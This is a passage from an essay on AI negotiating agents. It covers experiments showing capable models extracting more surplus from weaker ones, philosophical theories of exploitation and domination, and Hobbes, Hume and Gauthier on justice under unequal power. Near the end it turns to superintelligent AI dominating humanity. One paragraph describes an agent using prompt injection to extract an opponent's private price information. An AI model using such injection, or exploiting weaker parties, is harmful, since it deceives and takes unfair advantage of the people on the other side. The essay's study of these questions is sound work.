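The buyer and seller of a bike mainly bargain over price. In many other negotiations, the parties can also improve the deal for both sides, so a capable agent may help its opponent as well as its owner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), using more than 30 models in over 5,000 games where agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty or decided together which public projects to fund.

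More capable models raised the total value of the deals, but they also took more of it from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of today's leading models. The Princeton thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) measures exploitation by how far the stronger agent's result exceeds a fair benchmark, which for items and treaties is the division given by Nash's rule. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably get them better deals.

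Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the total gains from bargaining separately from how the agents divided them. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over the quantity of goods and the payment. The most capable group of models achieved 98.9 per cent of the largest surplus that any contract could produce, and the least capable group achieved 91.0 per cent.

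Capability also affected the division of the surplus, though less consistently. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the surplus, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped roles, the division moved by roughly 17 percentage points. But it also moved by 7 to 18 points when two companies' best models swapped roles. Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models.

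Project Deal could not have detected such differences because both of its models came from one company. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among models available in late 2025. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general tests but very different results in bargaining. A general ranking of models is therefore only a rough guide to which one will get the better deal.

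Patience had the strongest influence on the division in Liang and Xu's experiment, as Rubinstein's theory would predict. The instructions gave each agent a discount factor that the other agent also knew, and these discount factors accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design produced. An agent's owner can set this number freely, however much delay would really harm the owner. Adam Smith's workman, who could not last a week without wages, could in principle send an agent that bargains as if he had a year's savings. But this would work only if the employer's agent believed it, and the workman would still go hungry if the negotiation were long.

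### Roles and rules

The same capability gap can matter a great deal in one role and hardly at all in another. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models, all now old, bargained over cars, electronics and houses with real retail prices. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator in both roles, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest.

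Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. This may be because only the seller knew the wholesale cost, so even a very capable buyer had to guess how far the price could fall. As a seller, o3 held out for high prices but closed fewer deals than average, which reduced its total profit, a risk that Rasmusen's tough bargainers also run.

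How agents communicate also affects the outcome. When Liang and Xu allowed numerical offers but no conversation, GPT-5-mini's average share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. Under the same rule, results for Google's two stronger models shifted in the sellers' favour. A marketplace's choice between chat and a simple form would therefore shift money between buyers and sellers, perhaps unintentionally.

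Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games were. The earlier thesis version, however, found the strongest signs of exploitation in treaties and the division of items. In the public-projects game, agents often struggled to coordinate when money was scarce. The conference abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more competition reduced the total payoff, and that greater capability did not always bring better results in highly competitive games. Early tests with more than two agents suggested that a capable agent can keep its advantage in a group, and sometimes increase it by forming coalitions, so greater numbers may not protect weaker agents.

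### Advantages that agents fail to use

In theory, a party with good alternatives or little time pressure should get a better price. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents bargain this way, using the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining against a copy of itself, settled at median prices from $225,000 to $228,500.

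The researchers then strengthened or weakened one or both sides' positions by changing their alternatives and deadlines. When the models also had details about the house and the local market, three of the four reached the same median price whether the seller was strong or weak. The fourth, o4-mini, settled at $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak, the opposite of what theory predicts.

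Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better. They tested only four small, inexpensive models, which is a narrow basis for that claim, and Liang and Xu's later results are evidence against it. Both sides also used the same model, so the experiment did not directly test a capable agent against a weak one. It does show that an agent can hold a strong bargaining position and gain nothing from it.

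Knowing what the other side wanted didn't reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. A good negotiator would use this to concede terms it cared little about and demand something valuable in return.

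In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But sellers who knew what the buyer wanted tended to concede it without getting enough in return, so informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones and their buyers did better. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the two agents' combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148. Requiring each agent to write down, before every offer, what it would give and what it would ask for did not make the final deals more efficient.

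The final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the two agents valued. Ríos and colleagues also found that the opening offer correlated closely with the final price, at about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when each bargained with itself. If the opening offer affects the final price, a person with a weak agent might recover some of the loss by telling it to make the first offer and ask for a lot.

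These failures are compatible with the price gaps in Project Deal, because an agent can get better prices by asking for more at the start and finding more bidders, without understanding its opponent deeply. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models, including leading ones, bargain with the same simulated opponents. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the surplus they took and how well they judged the opponent. A future agent could therefore still gain by using its leverage and information better, as Sechser's coercer would if it could tell weak targets from tough ones.

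### How much the weaker side loses

The weaker side usually does better with a deal than without one. GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent of the surplus, which was more than it would have got by walking away. Sellers in Project Deal had told Claude the lowest price they would accept, so a sale at $38 was presumably still worth making.

The clearest exceptions look like mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the best. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Stanford HAI's account of that work, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. A simple program that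 blocks deals outside the owner's limits would prevent most such losses, but it would not get the owner a fairer share of the remaining deals.

People with weaker agents also get worse deals than they would with better ones. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable. That would be $600 on a $30,000 car.

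It is less clear whether a weak agent does worse against a strong one than against another weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two weak agents create a surplus of 80 and split it equally. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and raises the surplus to 90. If the stronger agent takes 60 per cent, the weak one gets 36, which is less than before. If it takes 52 per cent, the weak one gets about 43 and so gains, though less than its opponent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a result that leaves nobody worse off. Project Deal can't answer the question for Haiku's users because Anthropic ran no market in which every agent was Haiku.

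### Small stakes and simulated goods

Half the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less, the traders were colleagues, and Anthropic had supplied the money. Most of the other experiments used imaginary goods. If a house or a year's wages were at stake, people might check every offer, hire a lawyer or pay for a better agent. Companies would also have more reason to train agents specifically to win. It is hard to say which of these responses would matter more.

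In Project Deal, chance determined who had the stronger agent, but in a real market people would choose their agents. If the best models are cheap, many gaps could disappear. Gaps are most likely to last where one side bargains far more often than the other. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A 2 per cent improvement on all those contracts would pay for a lot of work on Walmart's agent, while a supplier with one contract has much less to gain from matching that agent.

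The newest models may also bargain differently. Yale researchers have analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The December announcement did not name the models or the winner.

In nearly all these experiments, the weaker agent could refuse a deal, and the stronger one could not seize the goods or take away its alternatives. They therefore provide evidence about haggling but very little about coercion. Vaccaro's negotiations included a partial exception, also described by 凤凰网, in which an agent tried to get private information out of its opponent by prompt injection. This means putting instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will obey them. If that worked reliably, a capable agent could learn its opponent's lowest acceptable price or make it accept a deal,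 and the weaker agent's right to refuse would give it little protection.

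## When using an advantage counts as exploitation or domination

When a weaker agent in Project Deal sold a folding bike for $38 instead of $65, the owner presumably still gained. If the buyer's side nonetheless wronged the owner, philosophers would call the wrong exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of another party, even in a deal that benefits them. They distinguish exploitation from domination, which is the power to interfere with another party at will, whether or not one uses it.

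The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives a counterexample to defining an unfair deal as one in which one side takes most of the surplus. A seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 per cent of the surplus, so by that definition she is exploiting the seller. Under Nash's rule, which the Princeton thesis on AI negotiators used as a benchmark of fairness, the seller could charge about $500,000 if the hiker had that much money.

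Nash's rule also takes each side's alternatives as given, however they arose. Suppose a thief empties a traveller's hotel room and leaves only her phone. With time she might sell it for $1,000, but she needs money now and would accept as little as $100. The only buyer she can find would pay up to $200. The rule sets the price at $150, although she would accept so little only because someone robbed her.

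### Three accounts of exploitation

According to the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, one party exploits another if it uses the other's weakness to get a much better price than it would in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side knows more than the other or is under undue pressure. Kuyumcuoğlu points out in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that this test looks only at the transaction and ignores how well off the two parties are otherwise. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town near famine, because that was the market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100.

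A competitive price can still reflect a very unequal society. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, imagines one in which women raise the babies and are numerous, while men are scarce. The women work long hours, and the men work little and earn a lot. He thinks the men exploit the women even if every market is perfectly competitive. Wertheimer accepted that a price could pass his test and still be unjust, all things considered.

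The economist John Roemer looked at what each side owns before the deal. Imagine a society made up of two groups, A and B. In Roemer's best-known version, A exploits B if three conditions hold:

1. B would be better off if it left the society with its own skills and an equal share per head of all transferable property, such as land and machines.
2. A would be worse off if it left on the same terms.
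3. A would be worse off if B left with only what B now owns.

*Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis 2013) discusses Roemer's example of two producers, Robinson and Friday. Robinson has much more capital. Without trade, Robinson must work eight hours to meet his needs and Friday must work sixteen. With trade, Robinson works four hours and Friday twelve. Each gains four hours, but Roemer still holds that Robinson exploits Friday, because Friday would not have to work for him if they had equal shares of the capital.

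Roemer called this capitalist exploitation. To define "socialist" exploitation, he imagined the departing group also taking an equal share of skills and talents. Talents can't actually be transferred, but under this test an able party can count as exploiting a less able one even when both own the same amount of property.

Roemer's conditions sometimes identify the wrong party as the exploiter. Suppose Rich has three units of capital and Poor has one. Poor wants only to subsist and write poetry, so he pays Rich to work his one unit and lives on what is left. All three conditions hold, so Rich would count as exploiting Poor, even though Rich is the one working for Poor. According to *How exploiters dominate* (Vrousalis 2019), Roemer came to think this was a mistake and replaced the third condition with a requirement that the exploiter gain from the exploited party's labour.

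Vrousalis takes that change to show that exploitation depends on who serves whom, and why. He defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. In his sense of "domination", A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power as the reason for doing what A wants. A good doctor has power over a patient but doesn't dominate him, because the patient takes the medicine to get well. A highwayman does dominate a traveller, who hands over his money only because of the gun. The victim need not be poor. If Mark Zuckerberg made Bill Gates mow his lawn for a year by threatening to reveal Gates's secret, that would also be exploitation.

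The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that people often profit from others' weakness without wronging them. In his example, the only surgeon in a remote region could demand everything a cancer patient owns but charges a modest price. Vrousalis answers that such a surgeon does not clearly dominate the patient. But whether the price is modest or ruinous, the patient has reason to pay it because he wants to live and nobody else can operate. The two cases seem to differ only in price, which brings back the question of what a fair price is.

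### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has revived a Roman idea of freedom on which a slave is unfree however well his master treats him. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, an employer might have the power to fire a worker for speaking about politics but let her say what she likes at election time. On Pettit's view, she is still not free, because she speaks by the employer's permission.

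In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit described the Romans' example of a slave whose master is so kindly and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave seems more capable than his master, but like the prisoner who could run a bank, he has abilities that do not give him power, and his master still dominates him.

Pettit thinks people can differ in power without one dominating the other. He is concerned mainly with the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. People are secure enough in these if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law provides most of that security, but social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain a richer neighbour.

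In 2013, Vrousalis rejected an earlier version of this theory, under which power was arbitrary if it failed to track the weaker party's interests. He objected that republicans had not settled what those interests were. In the 2026 paper, "arbitrary" means something like "unchecked". This avoids the problem, but much now depends on which checks are strong enough.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to the friendly superintelligent AI that some researchers hope to build. Sparrow argues that such a system would still dominate people if it could interfere in their lives without regard to their interests, just as a pet remains a pet when its owner is kind. This follows if only the system's own goodwill restrains it. If people could reliably overrule it or switch it off, it could not interfere in their lives at will, even if it was much more intelligent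 than they were.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three accounts of exploitation and Pettit's account of domination to four cases. Some verdicts are inferences, because the theories' defenders did not discuss every case.

| Case | Fair market price (Wertheimer) | Unequal endowments (Roemer) | Enrichment through power (Vrousalis) | Unchecked power (Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rescuer charges a drowning man his fortune | Exploitation | Exploitation only if unjust inequality lies behind it | Exploitation | Not clearly domination |
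| A kind master never interferes and takes nothing | No exploitation | No exploitation | No exploitation | Domination |
| An expert out-negotiates a novice at a price both call fair | Exploitation if the price is far from the market's | Exploitation only if talents count | Exploitation only if the expert has power over the novice | Domination only if the expert could deceive the novice at will |
| A seller does not know that a better representative would have won more | Exploitation if the price is far from the market's | Exploitation only if unequal property explains the gap | Exploitation only if the buyer has power over the seller | Domination only if the buyer could interfere at will |

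If several boats were competing to pick up the drowning man, the price would fall to roughly the cost of the detour, so the rescuer clearly exploits him by Wertheimer's test. Vrousalis uses a similar case against Roemer, in which someone is stuck in a pit. The victim may have started with as much property as anyone else and decided not to buy cheap insurance, so the deal may not result from an unjust inequality.

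A defender of Roemer could reply that justice requires rescuing someone when it is easy to do so, which would make the threat to withhold rescue unjust. This reply is weaker if the man jumped in on purpose. Some philosophers would then let the rescuer charge more, because people who could always count on a cheap rescue might take risks at rescuers' expense. But one can accept that and still think there is a limit to what the rescuer may charge.

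Pettit's definition fits this case badly because the rescuer seems to add an option, though on terrible terms, rather than take one away. But if the man had a right to be saved, the threat to leave him would look more like interference.

A kind master who takes nothing from his slaves gains nothing unfairly, so none of the three accounts of exploitation applies to him. Vrousalis gives the example of an owner who takes a surplus from one slave, while another produces just enough to stay alive. The owner exploits only the first. Vrousalis counts slavery as a standard case of domination, but his test depends partly on whether the master is disposed to use his power. A master who would never use it is therefore a harder case for Vrousalis than for Pettit.

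**The expert and the novice.** Suppose a dealer buys a clock from a novice for $300 and both call the price fair. If the clock would fetch $320 in a competitive market, Wertheimer would not call the sale exploitative, even though the dealer was the better haggler. If it would fetch $2,000, he would, even though the novice thinks the price is fair, because she doesn't know what the clock is worth.

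Knowing more than the other side is not always unfair, since knowledge takes time and money to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that universities earn income by selling it. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson has proposed a further condition, that a party that gains unfairly exploits the other only if it believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong the other. A dealer who knows the clock's value would then exploit the novice, but one who honestly misjudges it despite taking care would not.

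Vrousalis, by contrast, thinks people can exploit without knowing it. He imagines a poor man who must sell his expensive coat to buy food. The buyer takes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and so exploits him by mistake. The clock's owner is in a different position if she can simply keep the clock, because the dealer then has little power over her.

For Pettit, domination depends on what the dealer could do. Deception and manipulation count as interference, so a dealer who could deceive the novice whenever he liked, without fear of penalty, would seem to dominate her in that choice even if he always bargained honestly. This is one way a gap in ability can itself amount to domination.

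**The weaker representative.** The $38 price for the bike was not necessarily unfair just because the owner could have got $65, since the buyer may have overpaid at $65. To judge the price on Wertheimer's account, we would need to know what such bikes sell for in a competitive market. On Roemer's account, it matters that people can usually buy a representative, unlike a talent. If a seller has a worse representative because he is poorer, the gap comes from unequal property, which the standard version of Roemer's theory can take into account.

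The seller's ignorance matters more for what outsiders should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be a mild paternalist case for stepping in if someone accepts a bad deal only because she does not know that a better one is available. That case disappears if the bad deal is the best she can get.

### The non-worseness objection

Suppose a man drives a truckload of generators to a town after a hurricane and sells them for several times the usual price. Many people would say that he exploits the buyers. The objection to this view goes as follows:

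1. He could permissibly have stayed at home and sold nothing.
2. The buyers freely agree to the price, both they and he are better off than if he had stayed at home, and the sales harm nobody else.
3. If a deal is free, benefits both sides and harms nobody else, it cannot be morally worse than a permissible refusal to deal.
4. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is also permissible.
5. Therefore it is permissible for him to sell at the high price.

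Philosophers call the third premise the non-worseness claim. Wertheimer coined the name but rejected the claim. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) explains that the claim is appealing because people object to exploitation out of concern for the victims, and that concern favours a deal that helps them a little over doing nothing for them.

One reply is to deny the first premise. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* suggests that the puzzle may show that neglect is worse than people think, not that exploitation is less bad. This is convincing for the drowning man, since most people already believe a rescuer must help when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. It is less convincing for the generators, because it implies that everyone who could have driven a truck to the town and didn't was also in the wrong.

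Another reply is that the harsh deal should be compared with a fair deal as well as with no deal. Vrousalis adapts the fable of the ant, who worked all summer, and the grasshopper, who sang and now needs shelter. The figures show how well off each would be.

| Ant's choice | Ant | Grasshopper |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Offer shelter in return for sweatshop labour | 12 | 2 |
| Offer free shelter | 10 | 3 |

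Vrousalis argues that if Ant helps, he should not choose the sweatshop when he could give shelter without being worse off, and that we can say this without deciding whether Ant must help at all. The example is persuasive partly because Ant loses nothing by giving shelter. If doing so reduced his score to 6, fewer people would insist on it.

This reply has an awkward consequence if Ant is unwilling to offer free shelter. If the sweatshop is wrong and doing nothing is permissible, it seems that Ant ought to do nothing, which leaves Grasshopper with 1 instead of 2. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, finds it hard to accept that we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them, but thinks that avoiding this conclusion seems to require a counterintuitively demanding view of morality.

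We may be able to avoid the conclusion by denying the fourth premise. The sweatshop could be better for Grasshopper than nothing and still wrong him, because Ant uses Grasshopper's need to extract labour when Ant could easily do more for him. A bystander could then blame Ant for the terms without wishing that Ant had stayed away. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defends the related position that an employer can act wrongly by paying low wages while others are right not to prevent it.

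Ferguson (2025), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, is more willing to accept the objection's conclusion. He argues that if the weaker party's consent is valid and has its usual moral effect, many standard cases of exploitation are not wrong. Whether these cases are wrong then depends largely on what makes consent valid. Desperation alone doesn't invalidate it, since patients can consent to surgery they need to survive. A better reason to doubt the drowning man's consent is that the person asking for it could save him with almost no effort or risk and is threatening to let him die.

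A government also needs to consider how the stronger party would respond to a limit. If there is only one boat, a rescuer whose fee is capped might still save the man, because the rescuer would prefer a small fee to none. In a competitive market, where sellers cannot afford to charge less, a cap could make them stop selling and leave buyers without the product. Governments can also make people less vulnerable, for example by paying benefits that let workers turn down the worst jobs.

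### Objecting to the gap or to its use

Wertheimer objects only to the use of an advantage. He accepts that a dealer may know far more than his customers, as long as the dealer charges them close to the market price. Vrousalis also calls a relationship exploitation only if the stronger party profits from its power. But he warns that differences in talent and knowledge could produce domination even in a society that had abolished capitalism, because experts could live off the labour of people who depended on them.

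Roemer focuses on unequal starting positions, but he calls them exploitative only if the better-placed party gains from them. The standard version of his theory leaves out differences in talent, and superior ability can make a gain exploitative only in the "socialist" version.

Pettit objects to inequality in unchecked power, whether or not anyone uses that power, but not to inequality in capability itself. A highly capable party need not dominate anyone if courts, rivals or other outside forces can reliably restrain it. The remedy is therefore to strengthen those checks, which does not require making the two sides equally capable.

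The philosopher Niko Kolodny comes closer to objecting to inequality as such. As Pettit describes his view, one person can be subordinate to another simply by having less power or status, even if the other cannot interfere with her. But this happens only if they are individual human beings in a real relationship and either are aware of the difference or act on it.

All these writers assume that stronger parties owe weaker ones fair or respectful treatment. David Hume thought that justice, unlike kindness, might not apply if the gap in power were large enough.

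## Whether justice requires rough equality of power

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the strongest people need rules, because nobody is strong enough to be safe without them. He granted that some people have stronger bodies or quicker minds, but wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He pointed out that people lock their doors before they sleep, even in countries with laws and armed officers. He thought minds were more equal than bodies, because good judgement comes from experience, which people gain equally if they spend equal time on the same things.

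This equality leads to war at first. Two people who want the same thing both hope to get it, so they become enemies, and each has a reason to attack before the other does. People can end this war by agreeing that each will give up the right to take whatever he can, on condition that the others do the same. Hobbes thought it would be foolish to give up this right alone, because the others would attack anyone who did.

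On this account, the strong accept rules because they are in danger. Someone no plot or alliance could hurt would not have this reason to give anything up. In a later chapter, Hobbes accepted this conclusion about God, whose right to rule he derived from irresistible power.

### Hume's powerless creatures

A century later, David Hume argued that justice, by which he meant mainly respect for property, exists only because it is useful. In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he tested the idea by imagining situations in which property would serve no purpose. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would claim property, just as nobody owns the air. If people cared as much about their neighbours as about themselves, they would not need to mark off their fields. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever might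 save him, whoever owns it. Hume concluded that justice belongs to ordinary life, where goods are fairly scarce and people are fairly selfish. The philosopher John Rawls later called these conditions the circumstances of justice.

Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us or ever make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity, meaning something like kindness, would oblige us to treat them gently. But justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take, because "our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold their possessions.

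His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules of justice bind people only because keeping them is useful.
2. Restraint towards another party is useful only if that party could otherwise resist or retaliate.
3. The creatures can do neither.
4. So justice does not restrain anyone in dealing with them.
5. Kindness does not depend on the other party's strength, so it still applies, and it is the creatures' only protection.

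The second premise is the weak point, because it leaves open who has to find the restraint useful. Hume says justice serves the public. If the public includes the creatures, a rule against robbing them could be very useful to it. If the public includes only the strong, the argument assumes what it was supposed to show, that the weak don't belong.

Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, describes how scholars disagree about this. Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum connect the passage to Hume's view that people first set up rules of justice out of self-interest. The second premise then makes sense, since the strong gain nothing by holding back. Arthur Kuflik and Simon Hope reply that Hume thought people also value justice for the sake of society once its rules are established. Their reading makes Hume's account more attractive, but it makes his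 exclusion of the creatures from justice harder to explain.

The strong might also gain from restraint if the creatures worked harder when they could keep what they produced. Hume defends property partly because it encourages industry. In Thompson's model of superintelligence, people protect themselves in this way, by threatening to produce only enough to live on. But withholding work is a form of resistance, and Hume stipulated that his creatures could not resist.

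### Animals, American Indians and women

Hume gave three examples of power so unequal that justice might not apply. He thought humans plainly had this kind of power over animals. The "great superiority" of Europeans over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, men reduced women to a similar slavery and let them own nothing. Men had enough bodily force to maintain this if they stayed united, but Hume thought women could usually break the men's alliance by their charm and win a share of society's rights.

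It is unclear whether Hume was defending this treatment or only explaining it. Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thought he really had women in mind. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had not made equality of power a condition of justice, but it had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women, which raised the question of whether women had any part in making the rules that bound them. On her charitable reading, Hume meant that the powerless cannot depend on rules made by the strong for the strong, although such rules may happen to protect them. Children, for example, have rights under laws they do not make. This claim is sensible but weaker than Hume's, since he wrote that the creatures could not possess any right at all.

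Limongi thinks the passage is about how the boundaries of justice widen. The creatures are hypothetical, and the real examples differ by degree, from animals, who have no part in the rules, to women, who fought for and won a part in them. A few lines later, Hume describes justice spreading from families to societies, and then between societies as they begin to deal with one another. Limongi also reads "tempted us to imagine" as a report of what Europeans believed, and notes that Hume criticized them for abandoning humane treatment, which he thought people owed even to animals. She accepts that Hume himself asserted that Europeans were superior.

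Hume's wording about American Indians favours Limongi, since people are usually tempted to imagine things that are false. But this defence has the uncomfortable implication that, if the Europeans had been right about how powerless the Indians were, their conduct would have been inhumane, though not unjust by Hume's argument.

Limongi also appeals to Hume's theory of sympathy, which holds that people catch the feelings of those around them. If so, any creature living among us could make us feel its resentment to some degree. But Hume seems to have meant retaliation, because he wrote about the *effects* of resentment and mentioned them alongside resistance. A slave's misery may trouble his master even when the slave has no way to retaliate.

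According to Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Hope thinks Hume's choice of another species shows that he meant to exclude such a large imbalance among human beings, who depend on one another. A story that Limongi retells from Hume's essay on marriage supports this. The women of Scythia find their husbands drunk, chain them up and put out their eyes. Although physically weaker than the men, they carry out the kind of secret plot that Hobbes had warned about.

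### How well kindness protects the powerless

Zagorac argues that humanity, in the sense of kindness toward others, restrains the strong less reliably than justice does, so the powerless may have reason to care which of the two protects them. On Hume's account, people can feel for anyone, including characters in a play, but they mostly help those close to them, and nobody thinks them wicked for it. Even strong sympathy may not lead to action. Kindness also leaves the imbalance of power as it is, and Zagorac finds nothing in Hume's account that would make the strong put a vital interest of the weak above an interest of their own.

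Strong agents who act out of kindness can also override what the weak want. Zagorac discusses an example from Michael Ridge in which the crew of an advanced spaceship finds rational beings on a dying planet. The crew can take them to another planet where they would live just as well, but the beings refuse to go. The crew moves them by force, out of humanity. The beings survive, but they are at the crew's mercy throughout, which Pettit would call domination.

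### Justice as mutual advantage

Some modern philosophers have tried to explain justice as a bargain that benefits all its participants, and they face the same problem as Hume. The best-known attempt is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier imagines people who know their own strengths, need not care about one another, and agree on rules that make them all better off. Each then has a reason to become someone who keeps such agreements with others who keep them, even when they could gain by cheating, because people can often tell who is trustworthy and refuse to deal with the rest.

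Gauthier limited the advantages people could bring to the bargain. Roughly, nobody may improve his position by making others worse off than they would have been without him, so a party can't rob the other side first and then treat the result as the disagreement payoff. But this limit covers only people who intend to cooperate. Suppose trading with a weak neighbour would bring a landowner $2,000 a year, while seizing the neighbour's land would bring $3,000 a year at no risk. The landowner does better without cooperation, so the theory gives the neighbour no protection.

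Gauthier accepted much of this result. He thought animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fell outside a morality based on mutual benefit. His theory also gives little protection to people who are easy to deceive. A party that can fake trustworthiness gets the benefits of cooperation without being trustworthy, so a large gap in intelligence could matter even when each side has something to offer the other.

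Rawls also included rough equality among the circumstances of justice. In the list quoted in *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), people's capacities are similar enough that "no one among them can dominate the rest", everyone is vulnerable to attack, and resources are moderately scarce. These conditions explain why people need to cooperate. But Rawls used two "moral powers" to decide who counts as a full member of society: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. He also imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. A strong party can't bargain for better terms there because it doesn't know that it is strong.

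Barry and Nussbaum treat Hume's conclusion as a refutation of the idea that justice is mutual advantage. If that idea were true, robbing people who could never fight back or repay a favour might be cruel but would not be unjust. Yet such robbery seems to be one of the clearest cases of injustice. Nussbaum extends the objection to the whole social contract tradition, from Hobbes to Rawls. She argues that it leaves out animals, people with serious disabilities and nations without resources because it is based on an agreement between rough equals.

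The objection is strong against mutual advantage as an account of what people owe one another. It is much weaker against the claim that self-interest alone will not make the strong respect the powerless. That claim may be true, in which case the powerless need some other protection.

### Whether self-interest can be stretched to cover the weak

Defenders of mutual advantage can reply that very few people are powerless in Hume's sense. This is plausible for most adults, who can form alliances, but not for infants. Infants have parents who care about them and would insist on rules to protect them, but this helps only those whom someone powerful already cares about.

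Another reply appeals to indirect reciprocity, in which one party treats another well because third parties are watching and will treat the first party accordingly. This works only if onlookers take mistreatment of the weak as a sign of how they would be treated themselves, and they may not. European states that made treaties with one another often did not object when their partners seized land in the Americas. Onlookers can even give the strong a reason to be harsh, as at Melos, where the Athenians feared that their subjects would take mercy for weakness.

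The strong may also not know whether they will stay strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a party could gain 10 by robbing a weaker one today, but has a 10 per cent chance of becoming weak later and then losing 200 to a robber, an expected loss of 20. Restraint today is worthwhile if it more than halves the chance of that later robbery. If the chance of becoming weak is only 1 per cent, the expected loss is 2, and restraint isn't worthwhile even if it guarantees good treatment later.

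This reply works well for illness and old age, which threaten nearly everyone. It gives men little reason to respect women, or humans to respect animals, because they don't expect to change places. Rawls's veil of ignorance removes that difficulty by making everyone uncertain of their position, but a party that knows it is strong can ask why it should follow rules it would have chosen only in ignorance. Rawls can answer that the veil makes the choice fair, though that is a moral reason and doesn't derive justice from self-interest.

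*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, uses both these arguments. The letter assumes that the system neither loves nor hates people. It urges the system to spare humanity because the system's supremacy may not last and later partners may judge it by what it did.

### People as the weaker or the stronger party

Barry noticed that humanity itself could be in the position of Hume's creatures if it met a species with much more advanced technology. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a similar situation, in which humanity bargains with an AI. If the AI does not care about people, they can end up better off than they were before AI only if

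share of resources people need for this < share of output the AI would lose without their help + share they could destroy in a conflict.

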